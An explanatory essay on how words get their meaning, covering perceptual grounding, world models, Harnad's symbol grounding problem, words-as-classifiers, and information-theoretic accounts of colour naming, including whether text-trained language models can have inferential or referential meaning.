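# Words, perception and world models: how language gets its meaning and whether a language system can represent the world

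## The claim and the terms it needs

Theories of word meaning try to explain what connects a word to the thing it is about, and what a person knows when they know a word. Philosophers, linguists and psychologists study these questions, as do computer scientists now that computers can produce fluent text. On one account, a learner first builds a model of the world by sensing it, then learns which words go with which states of that model. Other accounts start from the relations among words, the knowledge that writers leave in text, or the history that ties a name to its bearer. A small scene will introduce the terms of the dispute.

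A woman looks out of her window and sees a dog. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* reports that adults need about a tenth of a second to categorise what they see. In the higher visual areas of her cortex, members of the same category evoke similar patterns of activity, and members of different categories evoke distinct ones. Seeing the dog has given her a perceptual representation, which is a brain state that is produced by sensing something and helps her recognise that kind of thing again.

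She also knows things she can't see. The lawn is on the far side of the wall, the gate is open, and if the dog walks behind the shed, it will still exist and probably come out at the other end. All this belongs to her world model, an internal structure that stands for things, their relations and how they change. At this moment the model is in a particular state, with the dog in one place. She calls to the next room, "The dog is outside."

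That sentence leaves out most of the detail. She would have used the same words for a dog lying down, a different dog by the gate, or a bark in the dark. The mapping from states of her world model to sentences is therefore many-to-one, which means that different states can produce the same sentence. If f is this mapping, then f(s₁) = f(s₂) for some different states s₁ and s₂.

To come up with the word "dog", she needs a word–percept link, a learned connection between the word and perceptual representations, such as the look of a dog, its bark or the smell of wet fur. "The" and "is" don't refer to anything with a look or smell. "Outside" is in between, since it depends on where the dog is relative to the house and hardly at all on how anything looks. She knows "the" largely by how it is used with other words. It goes before "dog" and not after it, just as "is" goes with one dog and "are" with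 two. These are word–word links, learned connections between words, such as which words occur together or in what order.

### Four claims that come apart

The perceptual account generalises from this scene. It has no single author, and it is best treated as a combination of four claims:

1. The world model comes first. A learner has a perceptual model of the world before it has words, and can build one without them.
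2. The learner then acquires a mapping from states of the model to words, and the mapping is many-to-one.
3. Word–percept links fix what words mean.
4. Word–word links fix grammar.

Many people hold some of these claims and not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* (2015) describes several of them. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou holds that perception leaves selective traces in memory, that related traces combine into a "simulator" that can re-enact, say, red or lifting, and that words attach to simulators. This is close to the claim about meaning. But Barsalou also holds that syntax tells the listener how to assemble the simulations, so for him grammar is more than words connected to words. The linguist Ray Jackendoff also builds word meanings partly out of perceptual and motor knowledge, but he takes the basic pieces (thing, event, path, place) to be innate,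 which would mean that much of the model exists before any sensing. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam reject the claim about meaning, at least for names and for words like "gold", whose reference they trace to speakers' causal relations with the thing itself, but they could consistently accept the other three claims.

Some direct evidence supports the claim about order. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of awake two-month-olds while they looked at pictures from twelve categories, chosen partly because children learn the words for them early. Scans from 101 infants were steady enough to use. Activity in the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, already grouped the pictures by category, even after the researchers controlled for size, elongation, colour and compactness. The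 pattern of similarities among pictures correlated with the adult pattern at 0.58 in two-month-olds and 0.65 in nine-month-olds. The correlation was much lower, at 0.12, in a neighbouring region that responds to objects in adults.

So infants have visual categories long before they speak. But a category of still pictures is much less than a world model. The experiment did not test whether the infants expected anything to happen next, or whether the words they later learn attach to these same categories.

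### Two things called a world model

"World model" is the least settled term in the debate. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory found no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. The team traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the world and use them to try out actions before taking them. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the systems now called world models, and allows that even a policy that only chooses actions may contain one implicitly.

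*Generative Emergent Communication* (Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues, 2025) draws the most useful distinction for questions about language, between two types of world model. Type 1 is a predictive model that one agent learns from its own sensing and acting. Type 2 is structured knowledge about the world, its entities and their relations, which need not come from any single agent's experience.

They write the predictive kind as three probabilities, which the garden example can illustrate. The real situation at time t is zₜ. The woman never observes it directly, but she has an observation xₜ that depends on it through p(xₜ | zₜ). If the dog is behind the shed, she will most likely see only the shed. Her own action is aₜ, and p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ) gives the chances of each situation that might follow. If she calls, for example, the dog will probably come out. From everything she has seen and done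 so far, she infers a belief about the present situation, q(zₜ | x₁, …, xₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁), which is how she can truthfully report a dog when she sees only the shed.

A world model can also consist of general knowledge. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) counts anything that can be drawn as a graph of concepts as a world model, if it covers a sizeable share of everyday concepts and includes some recognisable relations, such as "is a kind of". The dictionary-like database WordNet qualifies. It records that a dog is an animal, but not whether a particular dog has gone behind the shed.

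Taniguchi and colleagues use the distinction to state a puzzle. A system that learns only from text lacks the body it would need to acquire the predictive kind and the access to the world it would need to acquire the other. They propose that such a system approximates a collective world model, recorded in language and drawn from many people's separate models.

Some definitions fall between the two. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require only that a network's internal state contain the current state of the world in a form that a simple function can read off. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera α turns the room W into an image, the first part of the network f₁ turns the image into an internal state, and a simple function g turns that state into the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains a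 world model if g(f₁(α(W))) = φ(W), where φ maps the room directly to that position. g must be simple because a sufficiently complicated g could compute the position itself. They also call a model "learned" only if no equally simple function could read the same information off the raw input.

By this standard, a program that plays perfect noughts and crosses from a lookup table need not have a model of the game, and a network may have one without being able to predict what an action will do. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, also require that the system's success depend on the match between its internal structure and the world's. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) instead centres its definition on prediction, where the model takes the current state and an action and returns the next state. The same network can therefore satisfy one definition but not another,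 so saying that it has a world model without specifying the definition conveys very little. The claim that the world model comes first concerns an individual agent's own predictive model.

### Inference and reference

"Meaning" also needs to be divided. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Diego Marconi separates two sides of knowing a word. The inferential side covers synonyms, kinds and what follows from what, such as that anyone who buys a car buys a vehicle. The referential side covers tasks such as naming a horse on sight or answering whether there are any spoons in the drawer. A zoologist who knows manatees from books will usually be stronger on the inferential side, while someone who has lived among manatees may well be stronger on the referential side.

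Brain damage can separate referential and inferential abilities. In 1976, Heilman and colleagues described a stroke patient who could name 23 of 25 common objects on sight but could not do any task that required inference from words. Kemmerer and colleagues found 14 patients out of 61 whose referential abilities had survived better than their inferential ones. It is more common for inferential abilities to survive better. The evidence that the two are separable is good for naming things by sight but weaker for reference in general, and brain imaging has not yet settled the question.

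These patients are a problem for the third claim if it is about the whole of meaning. The man who named 23 objects presumably still had his word–percept links, but he had lost something that most people would call knowing what words mean. The claim seems much more plausible as an account of only the referential side of meaning.

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing in the world that it picks out, and it is different from the ability to recognise that thing. Someone who can't tell a manatee from a seal can still use "manatee" to talk about manatees. Søgaard also distinguishes strong referential meaning, which ties words to the world itself, from weak referential meaning, which ties them to some representation of the world, such as the internal states of a vision system.

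### What a language model learns to do

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, that learns to predict text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", for example, a good model gives "be" a high probability. Training compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, over a body of text that often contains trillions of words. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly. Posttraining then adapts the model using example conversations and responses that people have ranked.

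Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that such a system can't do anything cleverer because it only predicts tokens. They call it a fallacy because it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Søgaard gives a reason to expect more than recall: a model has room to memorise only a small fraction of its training text, so it needs another way to guess the rest well. This leaves open what the model bases those guesses on.

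The leading models of 2026 learn from more than text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, lists images, audio and video among the pretraining data. Pretraining was followed by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through rewards for what it does. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* lists audio, video, images and text for a May 2026 model, and the company also builds models meant to let robots act in the real world. A text-only model is therefore not the state of the art, but it is a useful test case because it has no perceptual representations for its words to connect to. It faces what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem, and everything it gets right about dogs and lawns comes from text.

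### Six positions on language models

Søgaard sorted the published views on whether language models have semantics by which kind of meaning the models are said to have and where any reference comes from. Only five of the possible combinations had defenders, and he added a sixth.

| Position | Inferential meaning? | Referential meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | No, only syntax | No |
| P2 | Yes | No |
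| P3 | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal structure resembles the world's |
| P4 | Yes | Yes, because its words inherit their reference from human speakers |
| P5 | Yes | Only in chatbots, through human feedback |
| P6 (his own) | Yes | Yes, from internal structure and from inheritance |

The philosopher John Searle and the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller hold P1. Søgaard suspects that its defenders would settle for P2 if pressed, since models plainly handle synonyms and entailments in text they were not trained on.

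His case for going on to P3 rests on structural similarity, agreement between two systems in how their items relate to one another. Researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries by aligning one language's word geometry with another's, without any translated examples, and he argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only syntax and inference. That conclusion seems premature. Both geometries come from text, so they could have the same shape without either being connected to the world. The matches he cites with vision models and brain recordings bear more directly on reference, and he claims only the weak kind of reference for them.

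He objects to P5 by imagining a chatbot whose fine-tuning happened to change nothing. Its weights are identical to those of the model it came from, yet P5 implies that one of the two refers and the other doesn't, which he finds absurd. Followers of Putnam may disagree. In Putnam's best-known thought experiment, people on a distant twin of Earth use the word "water" for a liquid that looks and tastes like ours but has a different chemistry. Their word refers to their liquid even if nobody on either planet could tell the two apart. Anyone who accepts this already accepts that what is inside a speaker doesn't settle reference.

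Søgaard's objection to P4 is harder to dismiss. If a place in the causal chain is enough for understanding language, then a model that learned only that capital letters tend to follow full stops would count as understanding it. He settles on P6 because different words seem to need different routes to meaning, with colour words relying on internal structure and proper names on inheritance.

Someone who believes that links between words and percepts fix meaning will put a text-only model at P2, or at P1 if they don't count inference without percepts as meaning. Once the model also trains on pictures of dogs, they have no obvious reason to keep it there.

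## Words as learned labels for perceptual categories

In the best-known argument that words depend on perception for their meaning, Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each entry explains unfamiliar characters with other unfamiliar characters, and looking those up only leads to more. A good codebreaker might make progress, because codebreakers already speak a language and know what sort of thing people write about. But Harnad thought nobody could learn Chinese this way as a first language. He added in a footnote that the whole of Chinese literature would be no more use than the dictionary, so his argument also applies to text-only models.

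The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who interpret its output. The words in a book, for example, mean something only to its readers. Harnad's account of the problem builds on Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules about the shapes of the characters. The people outside understand his answers, but he does not.

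Harnad also thought the problem showed up in how programs behaved. A program could describe a scene sensibly but fail to infer that a telephone stays where it is after someone hangs up and leaves the room. Language models now get such things right, so this evidence no longer supports him, but his argument about meaning doesn't depend on it. Harnad allowed that if ungrounded symbols could do everything engineers want, engineers would have no reason to ask for more.

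### From sensory copies to zebras

His solution starts from two human abilities, which he calls discrimination and identification. Discrimination is telling one horse from another and judging how alike they are, and identification is calling a horse a horse rather than a mule or a donkey.

Discrimination, or telling things apart, requires only sensory copies. A horse casts a shape on the retina, and the brain forms an internal analogue of that shape, an "iconic representation". The brain compares two horses by laying one copy over the other and registering the mismatch. These copies are no use for naming because there are too many of them and they blend into one another, with nothing to mark the boundary between horses and mules.

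To name a horse, the learner needs a detector that reduces the copy to the features that distinguish horses from whatever they might be confused with. Harnad calls the detector's output a "categorical representation". Some detectors may be innate, but evolution could hardly have supplied one for every category people would need, so most must be learned from experience. Harnad suggests that a neural network could do this learning by receiving sensory copies with the correct names and adjusting its weights until it matched them correctly. The learned features are always provisional, since those that distinguish horses from cows may not distinguish horses from mules.

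The name "horse" then attaches to the detector. At this stage it is only a noise that the learner reliably makes near horses, and Harnad doesn't yet count it as meaning anything. It becomes a symbol once the learner can combine it with other names to say what belongs to what. His example is:

zebra = horse & stripes

Someone who can already recognise horses and stripes, and who is told that a zebra is a striped horse, could identify a zebra the first time they saw one. "Zebra" gets its connection to the world from the words that define it. Harnad went further in *The Origin of Words* (1996), conjecturing that every assertion in any language is about category membership. "Rabbits are white", for instance, places rabbits in the category of white things.

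The "&" in the zebra formula doesn't correspond to anything in the world that a detector could pick out. Harnad conceded that a few logical elements, such as negation, may have to be innate, so even he doesn't derive all of language from perception.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) rejects Harnad's solution altogether. One difficulty is that a horse detector will also respond to a realistic statue of a horse. If "horse" means whatever sets off the detector, the statue counts as a horse and the detector can never be wrong. Harnad could reply that other people will correct a learner who calls the statue a horse, but then the word's meaning depends partly on those people.

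### A word as a function

*Resolving References to Objects in Photographs using the Words-As-Classifiers Model* (Schlangen, Zarrieß and Kennington, 2015) describes an early system of this kind, built by the computer scientist Deb Roy in the early 2000s. Roy's system found the edges of objects in a video feed and measured each object's average colour, its position and its arrangement relative to the others. It then learned which measurements went with which words. It linked colour words to colours and prepositions to spatial arrangements, so even a word like "outside" may have a percept, though it would be the percept of a relation.

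In the words-as-classifiers model, every word is a function. It takes a list of numbers that describe an object and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how well the word fits. With only two features, redness r and roundness d, the function is:

P(word applies) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·r + b·d + c))

The learner finds a, b and c from examples. Suppose it has learned a = 8, b = 0 and c = −4 for "red", and a = 0, b = 10 and c = −6 for "ball". Three objects are on the table.

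| Object | Redness | Roundness | "red" | "ball" | "red ball" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.947 |
| Red brick | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.017 |
| Green ball | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.036 |

For the brick, "red" gives 8 × 0.8 − 4 = 2.4, and 1 / (1 + e^−2.4) is 0.92. To interpret a phrase, the model multiplies the scores of its words for each object, then rescales the products to add up to 1, as shown in the last column. "The" is instead an instruction to pick the object with the highest score.

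Schlangen and colleagues trained the model on photographs in which people had described individual objects. Many of the descriptions came from a game in which one player described an object and a partner had to find it. If a player typed "brown shirt guy on right", that part of the picture became a positive example for each of the five words. For every positive example of a word, the model was also given five negative ones, chosen at random from parts of other pictures that nobody had described with that word. Each object was represented by 1,031 numbers. A vision network produced 1,024 of them, and the other seven gave details such as position and size.

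On a set of photographs with about five marked objects each, the model chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 73% for a network that took in the whole phrase. On another set, where the descriptions averaged eight words, the scores were 43% and 61%. Longer descriptions probably hurt the simpler model because it doesn't track which word goes with which. For example, in "the thing next to the woman with the blue shirt", the thing need not be blue. Schlangen and colleagues left phrases of this kind out of the training data. They also doubted that detectors suited prepositions and other function words, but trained detectors for these words anyway.

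So words attach quite easily to good visual features. But the vision network had learned its features from photographs that people had already sorted into named categories, so naming had shaped the model's "perception" before it learned any words. The model therefore can't show that perceptual categories come before words. The scans of two-month-olds by O'Doherty and colleagues are much better evidence for that.

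The method can also work with very little data. In *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI be Paved with Words-as-Classifiers?*, Kennington and Schlangen (2025) describe a robot that could often learn a word from one use, given several camera frames of the object. They also point out that researchers use similar classifiers as probes to find out what a vision network has learned. To test for stripes, for example, researchers show the network striped and unstriped pictures and train a classifier to distinguish the resulting internal states. If the classifier succeeds, the network has something very like the "stripes" that Harnad needed for his zebra example.

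In a small experiment, Kennington and Schlangen combined the numbers such detectors had learned with a small language model's word representations. Multiplying the two sets of numbers raised the model's score on a test of sentence similarity from 0.78 to 0.81, and on a test of inference from 0.49 to 0.56. Adding them lowered the scores to 0.68 and 0.45, and joining the lists end to end didn't help either. Because only one of the three methods helped, the experiment is weak evidence that text-trained models lack something that vision provides.

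### Perceptual symbols and conceptual spaces

Harnad puts a layer of symbols on top of the detectors, but Barsalou thinks the mind can do without a separate layer. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes his objection to arbitrary mental symbols as the "transduction problem" of how perceptual experience gets translated into them. His own theory needs no translation because its simulators re-enact traces of past perception. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) summarises a version he wrote with the philosopher Jesse Prinz, in which thinking and perceiving share representations and areas of the brain. Combining simulations takes the place of Harnad's "&", so thinking of a zebra might amount to simulating a horse with stripes.

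The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors describes a concept as a convex region of a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue or size. Each object is a point in that space. A region C is convex if, for any two points x and y in C, every point between them, tx + (1 − t)y with 0 ≤ t ≤ 1, is also in C. For example, if two shades are both red, every shade between them is also red. The "red" classifier above has this property because it scores an object above 0.5 exactly when the object's redness is above 0.5, and any point between two such objects also has redness above 0.5.

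Convexity would make words easier to learn, since a learner who has seen two examples of a category could infer that everything between them belongs to it too. It may also help people agree on meanings. Gärdenfors and Massimo Warglien model communication as a continuous mapping between two people's conceptual spaces. Any continuous mapping from a closed, bounded convex region to itself maps at least one point to itself, and they treat such a fixed point as a meaning both people can settle on, even if they started with different spaces. But a region that is convex in one set of dimensions may not be convex in another, so the claim that categories are convex is informative only once someone specifies the dimensions.

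### Learning a word from few examples

Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reports that children say their first words at about twelve months, and estimates that they have heard only a few million words by then. No one marks out for them which object a word refers to. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined hearing a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit parts" or "a brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing at the rabbit won't settle which, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts.

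Harnad answers that more examples will settle what the word means. A language that can express everything English can must have some way to distinguish a rabbit, a rabbit part and a detached rabbit part, and its speakers will eventually face a situation where they say one and not another. If no situation ever separates two meanings, he thinks the difference doesn't matter. This seems right but incomplete, because the learner now needs the words for "part" and "detached" to be sure of the word for "rabbit". The answer therefore relies on links among words as well as links between words and percepts.

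Comparing situations clears up more ordinary confusions more easily. Suppose a child hears "dog" several times, always with a dog present, and that 1,000 other things are each independently present a tenth of the time. After n uses, about 1,000 × 0.1ⁿ of the wrong candidates will have been present every time, which is 100 after one use and one after three. In real life, though, leads turn up wherever dogs do, so comparing situations wouldn't rule them out. People also talk about dogs that aren't there, so a child who ruled out everything absent would sometimes rule out the right answer. It would be safer to keep a rough count of how often each thing is present when the word is used.

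Children also get help from other people. Kennington, following the psychologist Herbert Clark, stresses that they learn in face-to-face conversation, where each person can see what the other is looking at or pointing to. Gleitman and Trueswell (2020) treat learning from observation as mainly a matter of "easy words", and say that even these are hard to learn this way. The easy words can then help children learn harder ones. A child who knows "dog" and "ball" has a better chance of working out the verb in a sentence that contains both.

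All of this assumes that the child considers only a manageable number of meanings. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, argue that the number must be small. Suppose that what a child sees at one moment amounts to a million bits, and that a word could apply to any set of possible inputs. There are N = 2^1,000,000 possible inputs, so the word has 2^N possible meanings. Identifying one of them takes N bits, and each yes-or-no example supplies at most one bit, so the child would need at least N examples. N has about 301,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* makes the related point that possible concepts vastly outnumber possible things. Even three yes-or-no features, which describe only 8 kinds of thing, allow 2⁸ = 256 ways of sorting those kinds into members and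 non-members.

Children often need only a handful of examples to learn a word, and sometimes only one, so Wentworth and Lorell conclude that very few parts of a world model are candidates for a word's meaning. The argument shows only that few candidates can start out likely. If a child initially gives a meaning a 1 in 1,000 chance, singling it out takes about log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, however many unlikely alternatives exist.

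In their simplest model, the learner first sorts its experience into clusters and then attaches words to them. They ran a standard clustering program twice on measurements of about 150 irises, with different starting guesses, as if two people had sorted the flowers separately. The uncertainty about which cluster a flower belonged to in one run was 1.57 bits, and knowing its cluster in the other run reduced this to 0.22 bits. The two runs therefore produced nearly the same categories without any words, and naming about one flower from each cluster would be enough to teach the labels.

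However, both runs started with the same four measurements, whereas a child has to find out what is worth measuring. Wentworth and Lorell also say that simple clusters are far from rich enough for everyday vocabulary. Their counting argument is still a strong reason to think that a learner needs some structure before learning words. It doesn't show that the structure came from perception, so Jackendoff, who thinks the basic pieces are innate, could accept the argument too.

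### Words with nothing to point at

Kennington places words on a scale from concrete to abstract, with "ball" near one end and "utopia" near the other. Nobody can point at democracy, and a picture of people voting shows only one aspect of it. Harnad would describe such words as he described "zebra", using words that already have detectors. This works well for some of them. For example, a child who knows "red", "green" and "yellow" can learn "colour" as the category they all belong to.

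But very few words have a definition as tidy as that of "zebra". The "vanishing intersections" objection, as Harnad calls it, is that the members of most categories share no sensory property, and perhaps no property at all. Harnad replies that if people can sort things into a category successfully, something must distinguish its members, though it may take many definitions to connect it to anything they can see or hear. Something must guide the sorting, but it need not be perceptual, since people could also be relying on what others have told them or on an inference from a constitution they have read.

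Kennington cites research that found some grounding for all words, including abstract ones. This may well be true, yet the grounding may explain little of what an abstract word means. Someone might picture a ballot box whenever they hear "democracy", but they couldn't tell from that picture whether a country that holds rigged elections is a democracy.

Schlangen made a more flexible proposal in 2020, which Kennington and Schlangen want to build on. Each word has a "concept file" that can hold a definition, a place in a taxonomy, a detector and information about the contexts in which the word occurs. The file for "dog" might have all four. The file for "zebra" could have a definition long before it had a detector, and the file for "democracy" might never have a useful detector. This seems a better account of vocabulary as a whole, but accepting it means giving up the claim that links between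 words and percepts alone determine what words mean.

### Whether meaning has to be felt

A robot with excellent detectors might still experience nothing. If meaning something by "red" requires knowing what it is like to see red, a detector isn't enough. Harnad acknowledged this problem in his 1990 paper, which sets two tests for a grounded system. The system must be a proper symbol system, and it must be able to recognise and describe everything its symbols refer to. He wrote that passing both was "still no guarantee that our model has captured subjective meaning". In 1996 he accepted that his theory might describe only "a mindless, meaningless robot" that behaves exactly as if it were speaking meaningfully. He didn't think any theory of how people sort and name things could do better.

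Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Understanding without Consciousness*, think he had no need to worry. They separate structural meaning, which is how concepts relate to and constrain one another, from conscious access to that meaning. The mathematical idea of a group began in the minds of mathematicians such as Évariste Galois, but once they had defined it, groups had properties nobody had yet thought of. On this view, a system understands if it responds to the structure, whether or not it feels anything.

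They apply this to Mary, a character invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Then she leaves and sees red. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi say that she gains a new way of accessing what she already understood, but no new meaning. This seems to conflict with a footnote in which they say that human colour experience comes already organised into categories, so that Mary also gains "a certain meaningful content".

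Mary's case also doesn't separate experiencing red from learning to pick out red things by looking, because she has done neither in the room. A robot with a camera and a "red" classifier can pick out red things, whether or not it experiences anything. Someone who thinks Mary learns more of what "red" means when she leaves the room has to say which of the two she needed. If she needed only the ability to pick out red things, Harnad's robot already has it.

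The argument that understanding needs no consciousness therefore helps Harnad, because it removes the main reason to deny that his robot's words have meaning. But Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi also reject his claim that a system needs its own senses. They argue that human beings reach the world only through sense organs, nerves and other people, and that a language model reaches it through what those people write. If understanding requires only a grasp of structure, a detector is just one way to acquire that grasp.

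## What a many-to-one mapping keeps and what it loses

A "red" detector responds to both a brick and a cherry, and someone who hears only "red" can't tell which one the speaker saw. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, can measure how much the listener is missing. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, uses it to compare mappings as different as Morse code, human language and neural networks.

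Suppose a paint shop sells eight shades of blue-green, numbered from darkest to lightest, and a customer is equally likely to want any of them. Three yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one, because each good question halves the candidates, from eight to four to two to one. The choice of shade therefore carries 3 bits. The general formula, for a shade S with possible values s, is the entropy:

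H(S) = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s)

Now suppose the customer has only two words, "dark" for shades 1 to 4 and "light" for shades 5 to 8. After hearing "dark", the assistant still has four equally likely shades to choose from, which is an uncertainty of 2 bits. The word W has conveyed the difference, called the mutual information:

I(S; W) = H(S) − H(S | W) = 3 − 2 = 1 bit

The assistant now assigns a probability of 1/4 to each dark shade and 0 to each light one, so even the best possible guess will be right only a quarter of the time.

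A second word helps if it divides the shades differently. If the even-numbered shades are greener, "dark and greenish" leaves only shades 2 and 4 and adds another bit. "Dim" would add nothing if it covered the same four shades as "dark". Words can also differ in how much they convey. If "navy" meant shade 1 and "blue" meant the other seven, "navy" would convey 3 bits and "blue" only 0.19. The average would be 0.54 bits, because customers would rarely say "navy".

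Real listeners also seem to receive categories. In *The color communication game* (Brown and Lindsey, 2023), 70 English-speaking pairs and 63 Somali-speaking pairs played a game in which one player named 30 colour samples and the other tried to pick the sample behind each name. The partners' choices showed a categorical understanding of colour even when Brown and Lindsey ignored the names and compared only each original sample with the one the partner chose.

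### One scene, many descriptions

The paint shop is simpler than real language because each shade has only one word. The woman who said "The dog is outside" could just as truthfully have said "Rex is on the lawn" or "There's an animal by the gate".

The ManyNames dataset gives an idea of how common this is. Silberer and colleagues marked 25,000 objects in photographs and asked about 36 people per object for the first name that came to mind, according to *The Impact of Familiarity on Naming Variation* (2023). *Naming, Describing, and Quantifying Visual Objects in Humans and LLMs* (2024) reports that more than 90% of the objects received more than one name, with an average of 5.7 names per object. Some of the variation came from mistakes, often because people had named the wrong thing in the picture, so Silberer and colleagues ran a second round to remove them.

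Colour names can vary even more. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* describes how speakers of Hadzane, the language of the Hadza people of Tanzania, named 23 coloured tiles. The average speaker had a name for only about half of the tiles, and the group used an average of 8.1 different terms per tile. Yet 74% of the sets of tiles that a speaker gave the same name fell within a single category found in languages around the world. The speakers disagreed much more about the words than about which colours belong together.

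One word can also have several senses, as in the mouth of a dog, a cave or a river. *Shared structure of fundamental human experience revealed by polysemy network* attributes this to having a finite vocabulary for an unlimited number of ideas, since extending an old word is often easier than inventing a new one.

So the relation between states and words is many-to-many. A function can return only one output for each input, so it can't describe this relation. A better description is P(word | state), the probability that a speaker will use a given word when their world model is in a given state. The many-to-one mapping is the special case in which each state gives one word a probability of 1.

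A listener can work backwards with Bayes' rule, which combines how likely the speaker was to use the word in each state with how likely that state was to begin with:

P(state | word) = P(word | state) × P(state) / P(word)

Suppose 60% of customers call shade 4 "dark" and 40% call it "light", the figures are reversed for shade 5, and everyone agrees about the other six. After hearing "dark", the assistant should give shades 1, 2 and 3 a probability of 0.25 each, shade 4 a probability of 0.15 and shade 5 a probability of 0.10. The word now conveys about 0.76 bits instead of 1.

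### Naming as compression

A language could use one word for every colour, which would be easy to learn and useless, or thousands of words, which would be precise and a nuisance. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, argue that real languages strike a nearly optimal balance. The quantity to minimise is:

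F = I(M; W) − β I(W; U)

U is the colour, W is the word, and M is the speaker's perceptual representation of the colour. Because perception is slightly imprecise, M is a probability distribution over colours, highest at the one the speaker is looking at. The vocabulary's complexity, I(M; W), is the number of bits the word carries about the speaker's representation. Its accuracy, I(W; U), is the number of bits the word gives a listener about the colour. β sets how much weight accuracy gets relative to complexity.

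Without the blur, M and U would be the same, so the two terms would be equal and any β above 1 would favour a separate word for every colour. As an example of blur, suppose the eight paints come in four pairs of similar shades. Someone who looks at a paint gives a probability of 0.75 to the right shade and 0.25 to the other shade in the pair.

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | F when β = 2 | F when β = 6 |
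|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two words, four shades each | 1 | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| Four words, one for each pair | 2 | 2 | −2 | −10 |
| Eight words, one for each shade | 3 | 2.19 | −1.38 | −10.13 |

Going from four words to eight adds one bit of complexity but only 0.19 bits of accuracy, so it is worthwhile only if β is above about 5.3.

Zaslavsky and colleagues tested the theory on the World Color Survey, in which native speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips, and on similar data from American English. They treated each perceptual representation as a bell-shaped distribution in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space designed so that distances match how different colours look to people. For each language, they found the β that brought it closest to the theoretical optimum, then measured the remaining gap. In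 languages not used to set up the model, the gap averaged 0.18, compared with 0.70 under an earlier theory that measured complexity by the number of common colour terms. The average dissimilarity between the languages' actual categories and the optimal ones was also lower, at 0.18 under the new theory and 0.47 under the earlier one.

This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number per language. But the comparison isn't entirely independent of the data, because Zaslavsky and colleagues also used the way languages name colours to estimate how often people need to talk about each colour. Testing on left-out languages makes it less likely that this explains the fit. The theory also assumes a perceptual space that all speakers share, so it can explain how words might divide up that space but can't show that the space existed before the words.

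The theory also partly explains why speakers disagree about what to call colours such as turquoise, since a vocabulary can be close to optimal despite such disagreement. *Information-theoretic efficiency and semantic variation* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) reports that efficient systems have soft boundaries and often leave large regions of colour inconsistently named, as real languages do.

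How languages become efficient is less clear. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained pairs of networks to communicate colours to each other. The networks developed naming systems about as complex and accurate as human ones, and this depended on the networks having to use discrete symbols. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, found in simulations that communication combined with transmission from one generation of learners to the next worked better than either process alone.

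### Colour words from language models

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, asked 39 language models to name the same 330 chips, choosing from a fixed list of English colour terms. Text-only models received each colour as three numbers for its red, green and blue content, such as [0.28, 0.13, 0.27]. Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to the English system, but many others did badly, usually because they made too few distinctions. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions tended to do better. In Olmo 2, a model whose training they could follow, the match with English improved only slightly during pretraining and much more during instruction training.

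Showing the chips as images helped the smaller multimodal models but not the larger ones. All the models did poorly when the numbers were CIELAB coordinates, even though these correspond more closely to what people see. The models had probably learned a good deal about colour codes from web pages that pair them with names, but less about how colours look relative to one another.

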